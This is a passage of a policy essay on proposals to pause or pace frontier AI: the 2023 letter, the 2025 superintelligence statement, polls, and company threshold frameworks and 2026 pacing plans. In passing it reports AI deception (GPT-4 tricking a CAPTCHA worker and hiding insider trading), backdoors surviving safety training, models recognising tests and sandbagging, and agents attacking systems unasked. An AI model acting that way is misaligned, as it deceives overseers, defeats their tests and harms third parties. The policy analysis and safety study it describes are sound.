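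The comparison with bacteria goes too far, because people could learn something about deception from models of GPT-4's generation. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 described how testers got it to trick a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA. In November 2023 the British evaluator Apollo Research put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio, where it traded on an inside tip and then hid this from its managers. Two months later, researchers at Amodei's company published an experiment in which they trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In each case, researchers had to construct the situation in which the deception appeared.

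Both experiments went ahead without a pause, however, so they don't show that a pause would have helped. A six-month halt in 2023 would have given researchers six more months with GPT-4. If every later model had also arrived six months late, researchers would have had no more time to study each of those than they actually had. Amodei's argument holds for research that needs capable models, where a month gained in 2026 is worth more than a month gained in 2023.

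It doesn't hold for work that takes time however capable the models are. Governments can recruit inspectors, write laws and set up a register of large computing centres while AI is still fairly weak. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, in November 2023, less than eight months after the letter. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, more than two years after the letter, and officials had started drafting the wider law long before the letter appeared. So six months might have been enough to create a testing body, but not to pass a law and bring it into force.

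Some of this work is unfinished. The signatories asked in 2023 for independent experts to oversee laboratories, but Amodei did not commit Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access until September 2026. He notes that bank supervisors already work this way, so adopting the idea did not require better models. The US Congress had passed no law regulating AI development by late October 2026, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

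Amodei fears that, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. If he is right, a law that takes two years to prepare will be too late. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring gets harder the longer governments wait, because hardware spreads and chip supply becomes less concentrated.

It would be unfair to blame all this on the failure of the pause. Governments could have built these institutions while training continued, and a six-month pause might have made them feel less urgency. But people could have used the time to start the slow institutional work, which answers Amodei's question about what they would have done with it.

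### Conditions instead of a date

The institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Daron Acemoglu, who co-wrote the model of gradual adoption, signed too. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 names early on, and the institute's website later showed 134,015.

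Signatories of the 2025 statement disagree about what it calls for. One of them, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Definitions of superintelligence also differ. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement's preamble, quoted in thezvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" such tasks. A system could meet Hardin's definition well before it met the preamble's.

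The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would end on schedule even if researchers had made no progress. The prohibition in the 2025 statement would continue until its conditions were met, which gives anyone who wants to build superintelligence a reason to fund safety research. The earlier complaint about how to use a fixed period therefore no longer applies. However, the prohibition could become permanent, which is one of the harms Bostrom warned about, and the hardware objection is strongest against a long prohibition.

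The first condition raises the information problem, because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence would be safe before anyone had built it. Collingridge thought such knowledge was unattainable. The Asilomar participants went ahead without it, relying on containment. A similar compromise may be unacceptable for superintelligence, since a single failure could be irreversible. If so, nearly all the evidence of safety would have to come from theory and weaker systems.

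The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how many must agree. Opinion was divided in 2023, when 38% of respondents to a survey of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. A panel of experts could assess the evidence, as panels did for the ozone layer. Its members would need to be independent of AI companies, because an industry can create an apparent consensus by funding research, as Robert Kehoe's long dominance of research on lead shows.

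Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which builds on the statement, would put an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. Those two governments would decide when to relax the rules, whereas the statement makes that depend on scientists and the public. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council would respond faster, and they think the halt might last decades.

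### What the public thinks

Polls give some idea of how far away public support is, at least in the United States. The institute commissioned one before releasing its statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) describes the method, and *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) gives the main results. Later polls asked more simply about speed. They include Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and an AP-NORC survey, which *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises. Mousicos reports on another poll that Bryson Gillette ran in September 2026.

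| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults, margin of error 2.2 points | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% "not until proven safe and controllable" or "never" |
| Same poll | Same sample | Support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Pew Research Center, 17 to 23 February 2026 | US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
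| AP-NORC, in Labow, 24 to 28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults, margin of error 2.9 points | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos, late September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Should companies build AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything"? | 58% opposed |

The finding that most Americans think AI is moving too fast looks reliable. Pew and AP-NORC got almost the same figure seven months apart, and AP-NORC drew its sample from a panel recruited by random selection. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) agreed. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

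Support for an actual pause is less certain. Before answering, respondents to the 2025 poll read that superhuman AI might follow human-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warned of extreme risks while supporters expected enormous benefits. The description presented both sides, but it gave respondents a reason for urgency that most people don't usually have in mind. Respondents could also endorse more than one policy. Since 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 37% must have supported both.

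The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the poll showed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% includes everyone except the 5% who wanted it as quickly as possible, so it also includes people who were unsure and people content to leave development to normal business processes. Adding that last group to the 5% gives 16% who accepted development under current conditions.

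The same poll suggests that the second condition would be hard to meet even if the first were met. About 30% of respondents said superhuman AI should never be developed. If everyone who wanted proof of safety accepted the scientists' verdict, and everyone who was ambivalent or already in favour agreed, support would reach about two thirds. The statement also doesn't define "strong" support, and the poll covered only one country, though the technology would affect all of them.

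Public concern has not put much pressure on politicians either. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, but they ranked it last among 13 issues. The poll was commissioned for a group founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against.

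## Company promises to stop at capability thresholds

No major developer accepted the six-month pause proposed in March 2023. That September, Anthropic promised instead to pause on its own if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic's example. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, which it had never invoked.

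### How a conditional pause works

These promises are stage gates that a company sets for itself. The company first names a capability that would be dangerous without precautions, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon, and decides which safeguards that capability would require. It then tests its new models. If a model has the capability and the safeguards are not ready, the company stops training or holds back the release until they are.

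Capability tests are meant to create the period that the dilemma of control rules out, when people know enough to act and can still do so easily. They provide evidence from the model itself before any customer depends on it, and the company has to accept a delay only if the tests find a dangerous capability.

People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can also agree on what should happen if a dangerous capability appears. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, had made this argument years earlier and had hoped that such agreement would lead to regulation. Commenters quoted the argument back at him in the online discussion of his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

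However, the company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether to stop. It always makes that decision under pressure from investors and rivals, even before the model has any customers.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic took the idea from the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous models required stronger safeguards. Anthropic described the levels it expected to need soon, ASL-2 and ASL-3, and left the later ones mostly undefined.

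According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic was more direct in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, which described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

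| Version | Promise to stop | Exception for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training if safety procedures fall behind | Only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
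| 2.2, May 2025 | Same | Same |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | The strongest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Same two cases, and Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in others | Same |

The exception in version 2.0 was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund observe that it made every commitment conditional in principle. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

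Anthropic also loosened some details of its policy before 2026. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that biological misuse would come mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, so the few employees able to steal a model added little risk. The reasoning may be sound, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company changed a standard to improve it or to avoid missing it.

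Anthropic (2026) said it made the larger change in February partly because it could not clearly tell whether its models had crossed its thresholds. The models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing these tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. It also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, and doubted that any company could meet the highest security standards without government help.

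Anthropic's main argument for giving up the promise was that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Because Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation, nobody learned whether a pause by one leading company would have embarrassed its rivals into pausing too.

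Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still in force in early December 2026, commits the company to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research:

- *Anthropic is ahead.* If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume earlier if it loses its lead.
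- *Rivals are careful.* If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good.

Neither commitment applies in a close race between companies whose safeguards are weak or unknown, which is where a pause would matter most. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case depends heavily on rivals creating similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

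Anthropic's chief executive has also made a broader promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he did not name a test that would show this.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI substantially revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework that September. The table compares these versions with Anthropic's July 2026 policy.

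| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that resists control |
| Speed of AI progress that counts as a threshold | Twice the pace without significant help from AI | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | Substantially above the 2020–2024 pace, for example double |
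| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group, with oversight by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| Promise to stop | Delay in the two situations described above | No release at the "High" level without safeguards, and no further development at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | No release of a model that reaches a critical level until an internal body accepts the safety argument |
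| If rivals are less careful | No commitment to adopt the strongest safeguards | OpenAI may relax its requirements | Google DeepMind may not adopt all its own measures |

OpenAI made the firmest promise of the three. Its "High" level covers models that make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" covers those that create new ones. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment. It must also conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

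These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Google DeepMind's clause is looser. The company presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and reserves the right to make its own adoption of them depend on what others do.

The companies could also come into conflict because their speed thresholds differ. If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic would probably declare its threshold met and Google DeepMind might well do the same, but OpenAI would not have reached the figure in its "Critical" definition, though it could still reach that level by developing a superhuman AI researcher. The company with the highest threshold can keep going longest without breaking its promise, and the other companies' frameworks take its actions into account.

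### What happened when models reached thresholds

Companies have now said that their models have reached several capability thresholds, or that they could not rule this out. In all four cases below, the company still released the model, with added safeguards.

| Date | Company and model | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out significant help with chemical or biological weapons | Released with ASL-3 safeguards |
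| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as "High" for biology and chemistry as a precaution | Released with extra monitoring and blocking |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Might have reached the early warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction | Released with extra safeguards |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as "High" for cybersecurity | Released with limits on some cybersecurity uses |
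| November 2026 | Anthropic, based on expected future models | Threshold for automated AI research met | Said it was evaluating the implications |

The first four cases are some evidence that the frameworks worked. Anthropic credits the RSP with pushing it to develop classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. A promise to stop can work even if no one stops, as long as it makes engineers finish the safeguards on time. But in these cases the safeguards were practical enough that the companies never had to choose between keeping a promise and releasing a product.

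The fifth case was more serious. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how Anthropic revised its stock-market filings. On 2 November the company said it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had met it. It based the second statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold by itself.

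A finding like this could have led Anthropic to consider a pause under the original policy. Under version 3.4, the company responded instead with plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish risk reports with outside review.

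Companies have delayed releasing models, but there is no public case of a framework forcing a company to stop training one. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests. It released the model the next month, after concluding that it fell short of the "High" threshold even when trained for misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws, and gave it to selected organisations to use for defence. Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from the RSP two months earlier, so the policy had no threshold for the danger that led the company to withhold the model.

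On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it had also delayed training its next model. Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps towards legislation he was proposing. These measures show that a leading company can tolerate some delay, which weakens the argument for dropping the pause commitment. But because they depend on the judgment of Anthropic's leaders, outsiders have no rule for predicting the next measure.

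### Whether tests can show when to stop

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to define a stopping point. The company redefined it in February 2026 and revised it again in April and July. By July, doubling the pace of progress meant making two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year at the baseline rate, which together makes training nine times as effective. At double that pace, training would become 81 times as effective in a year.

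METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in Anthropic's private report. In Anthropic's example, that would mean about 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to be sure of such a difference. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

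Anthropic has responded to this kind of ambiguity by applying safeguards before it is sure a model has reached a threshold, as it did with biological weapons in 2025. This works well when safeguards impose little burden. When the required response is a long pause, a company has a strong reason to decide that the threshold has not been reached. Williams and Freund report that this incentive in the old rules was one of Anthropic's own reasons for changing the policy. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks contested judgments are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

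Tests can also come too late. Anthropic's first policy set warning levels with a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. At the twelvefold annual growth used earlier to estimate the effects of a pause, a model would use up this margin in just under nine months. A company that tested every three months would always have more than five months to prepare safeguards, but one that tested every six months might have less than three. If the pace of progress doubled, the margin would last just over four months, and a model could go from safe to dangerous between two tests six months apart.

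In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because testing so often left its teams too little time to be thorough. It kept a rule that also required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which would leave about a month even at the doubled pace. It dropped the fixed sixfold margin because it did not think the science could support a precise figure. In 2026 it told investors that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. Letting the company declare a threshold met based on expected progress is a sensible response, but outsiders cannot check forecasts it keeps private.

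A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. The problem is worst for tests of how a model chooses to behave. Tests for dangerous skills are less affected, because a model would have to underperform deliberately to hide a skill, and testers can make this harder by training it to do its best on the task. Anthropic's policy also calls for outside reviewers who understand how tests can mislead. They can examine the company's reasoning, but they too have to judge the model from tests it may recognise.

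### Rewriting the promise, and what the law adds

Critics of the February 2026 change argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying, in more than a dozen conversations, that the policy bound the company in advance. Others said people had chosen jobs because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses, and that he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what.

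His reply describes his own writing fairly, but Anthropic had publicly called the policy a commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without safeguards. Williams and Freund criticized the change at first but later decided that admitting a constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow. They still worry that other companies will weaken their frameworks without publishing the kind of risk reports that Anthropic added in exchange. They also argue that a company that blames competition should press harder for regulation.

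California and the European Union have begun to regulate these frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards they use, and how they review the risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2% of any of these developers' annual revenue.

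A promise to stop is therefore enforceable in California if a company includes it in that framework, but the law does not require companies to make such a promise. A company can also amend the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, so breaking a promise in the RSP would not necessarily break the law. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which might cover a promise that the company never intended to keep.

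The European code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a conditional pause. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define levels of risk and decide in advance which they will accept. They may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires every provider of the most capable models on the European market to assess and reduce serious risks. Following the code is one way to show compliance.

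Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. A company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to defend them to a regulator that can act if it disagrees. The Commission's power is strongest over products on the European market. It is much less certain over a model that an American company trains and uses only in-house, which is where automated AI research would take place.

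## The 2026 campaign to pace frontier AI

Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay a model only if the company is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful too, so it can continue in a close race. In 2026, people at the leading AI companies began asking for limits that would bind all of those companies at once. Anthropic called for global coordination in June, and employees of several companies appealed to the US government in July. Dario Amodei published a plan in September and an outline for legislation on 30 November, when he also announced some short delays at Anthropic.

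### The summer appeals

The campaign is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. On 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human oversight. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they wanted a worldwide agreement to pause or slow the development of frontier models, the most capable AI models. They cited evidence from Anthropic itself, where the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Scientific American found the proposal short on specifics. Anthropic offered arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model and said all the leading laboratories would have to take part. OpenAI replied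 that no single laboratory should decide the pace.

Amodei turned to domestic law a few days later. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He complained that AI was advancing at "lightning pace" while legislation moved very slowly. This gap, known as the pacing problem, is one reason to slow the technology as well as speed up the law.

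The signatories of the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from competing companies and included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, and Amodei. The statement said that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked for help building the tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

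This request was modest, which is probably why so many rivals could sign. It also let them sign with different policies in mind. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes another signatory, Dean Ball, as saying that he and most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

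Ball reads pacing as a limit on acceleration, which need not make AI progress slower than it is now. Suppose AI capability doubles every four months today and would double every month once AI automates research. A policy that held the doubling time at two months would count as pacing, even though progress would be twice as fast as today. Such a policy would do little to address the concern that today's pace is already dangerous.

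Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, instead defined pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed in a given place. They argued that the United States could usefully start alone because slower American progress would also slow China, whose companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This partly answers the usual objection about rivals, but it doesn't address progress that Chinese researchers make themselves.

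### The September plan and the responses

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

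- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

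Anthropic committed only to the first of these. That measure does not slow development directly, but without it nobody outside a company could tell whether the company was keeping a promise to slow down. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

Parekh (2026), in the investor newsletter *AI*, recounts that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the September proposal within hours. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, and Washington then called it a hoax. The endorsements did not commit anyone to a particular limit. *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, in The Information, reports that Altman also took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and stresses how hard it would be for all the frontier developers to agree on one.

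On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order of the same day that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures might reveal that a company is moving too fast, but they set no maximum speed and require no wait between models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the Accord as a sign that the administration preferred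 working with AI companies to regulating them.

The Accord overlaps with the first step of Amodei's plan. He later wrote that it advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors can do much of the checking that pacing would require, but only after someone sets a pace for AI development.

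The global part of the plan also advanced slightly. Around the time of a Chinese state visit in September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline might help each government understand an accident in the other country, but it does not limit what either builds.

In mid-November, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knew what pacing meant in practice. He expected governments to try it eventually, perhaps after a frightening incident, and worried that they would rush to adopt a badly designed version if nobody had prepared a better one.

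### What the November essay would put into law

Amodei's second essay made the idea more specific by proposing federal legislation, based on five principles, for companies at or near the frontier. The first principle would require them to assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. This matters for pacing because most laws and company policies have focused on release, but a model can speed up AI research even if it is never released.

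The other principles concern outside checks and limits on speed. The table sets them beside the steps that Anthropic has taken itself.

| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's voluntary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Required at every frontier company, with access roughly like an employee's | Evaluators have begun work at the company |
| Testing and power to block | Mandatory tests by government or licensed third parties, and government power to block release, training or internal use | A pause in general releases of new frontier models, and a delay to one model's full internal use |
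| Wait before a new model helps build the next | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially | 14 days, as an experiment |
| Capability thresholds | No training or deployment past a threshold without matching gains in safety and security | Pretraining of the next model delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January |

*The power to block* is the strongest of these tools. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Officials would still have to make contested judgments about risk, but Lifland would rather a government make them than a company assessing its own product. The power would slow development directly only if officials used it, but a company might also delay a model to avoid a refusal, much as capability thresholds have pushed companies to finish safeguards on time.

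*The waiting period* needs much less judgment. For a fixed number of days after a company trained a significantly more capable model, it could not use that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. It could keep using older models for that work, and under Anthropic's version the new model could help with safety and security research immediately. Amodei calls this a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as saying that even a short wait prevents "the tightest version" of the loop, in which each model immediately starts improving the next. The wait also gives people time to study a model before it influences its successor.

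The thresholds resemble the stage gates that companies already set for themselves, except that a government could enforce them. They would slow only companies whose safety work lagged behind, whereas a waiting period applies equally to all. But thresholds depend on the same ambiguous tests that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy in February.

Anthropic also moved staff. Parekh reports that dozens of technical employees had already left the main capability teams for alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. This could slow progress more than some of the formal delays do, since those people no longer work on making models more capable, but it is also the easiest step to reverse without anyone noticing.

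On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, rather than how fast AI advances. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up.

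In practice this comes close to Amodei's thresholds, and it requires a measure of capability that rivals would all accept. OpenAI wants companies to publish their models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and released its own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). METR used those data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Publishing perplexity could reveal that development was speeding up before anyone had tested the resulting product. But perplexity does not show whether a model can make a weapon or escape human control, so regulators could not use it alone to decide what to block.

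### How much time the delays buy

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026), METR found that the horizon on its largely software tasks doubles about every 110 days. It had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours.

| Length of delay | Share of one doubling | Growth in time horizon over that period, on METR's trend |
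|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% | 9% |
| 42 days (six weeks) | 38% | 30% |
| 60 days | 55% | 46% |
| 90 days | 82% | 76% |

On this trend, a 27-hour horizon would reach about 29 hours in 14 days and 48 hours in 90 days. Society would forgo that much progress if all AI development stopped for the period. A waiting period stops much less, because people, older models and computers keep working. The company loses only the extra help the new model would have given.

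Suppose a new model lets a company do research 20% faster than it could with the previous model. If the company waits 14 days to use it, it loses about 2.3 days of research at the new speed. This delay is the wait multiplied by 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the new research speed divided by the old one.

| Effect of the new model on research speed | Delay from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
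|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

So the wait delays research only slightly while AI is a modest help to researchers, but by nearly its full length once AI does most of the research. This suits a rule meant to prevent runaway improvement, because it slows research mainly when that risk is high. Anthropic can also try the rule now with little delay, and learn whether it can keep a new model out of capability research before much depends on the answer.

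The calculation assumes that the company would otherwise have used the new model for research at once. If it normally spent two weeks testing a model first, a 14-day wait would change nothing. Depending on the definitions, a company could also use a partly trained version before the wait began, or describe an improvement as too small to count as advancing the frontier. Some work, such as fixing the software that runs experiments, helps both safety and capability research. Embedded evaluators could check which model the staff had used for which project, but someone would still have to write the rules for them to check against.

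If models improved steadily instead of in large jumps, the wait would mean that researchers always used a model at least 14 days old. On METR's trend, that model's time horizon would be about 8% shorter than the newest one's. With a 90-day wait, it would be about 43% shorter.

Lifland's group used a more detailed model of AI progress to estimate the effect on two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

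| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, used throughout the period of rapid progress | About two weeks | About four weeks |
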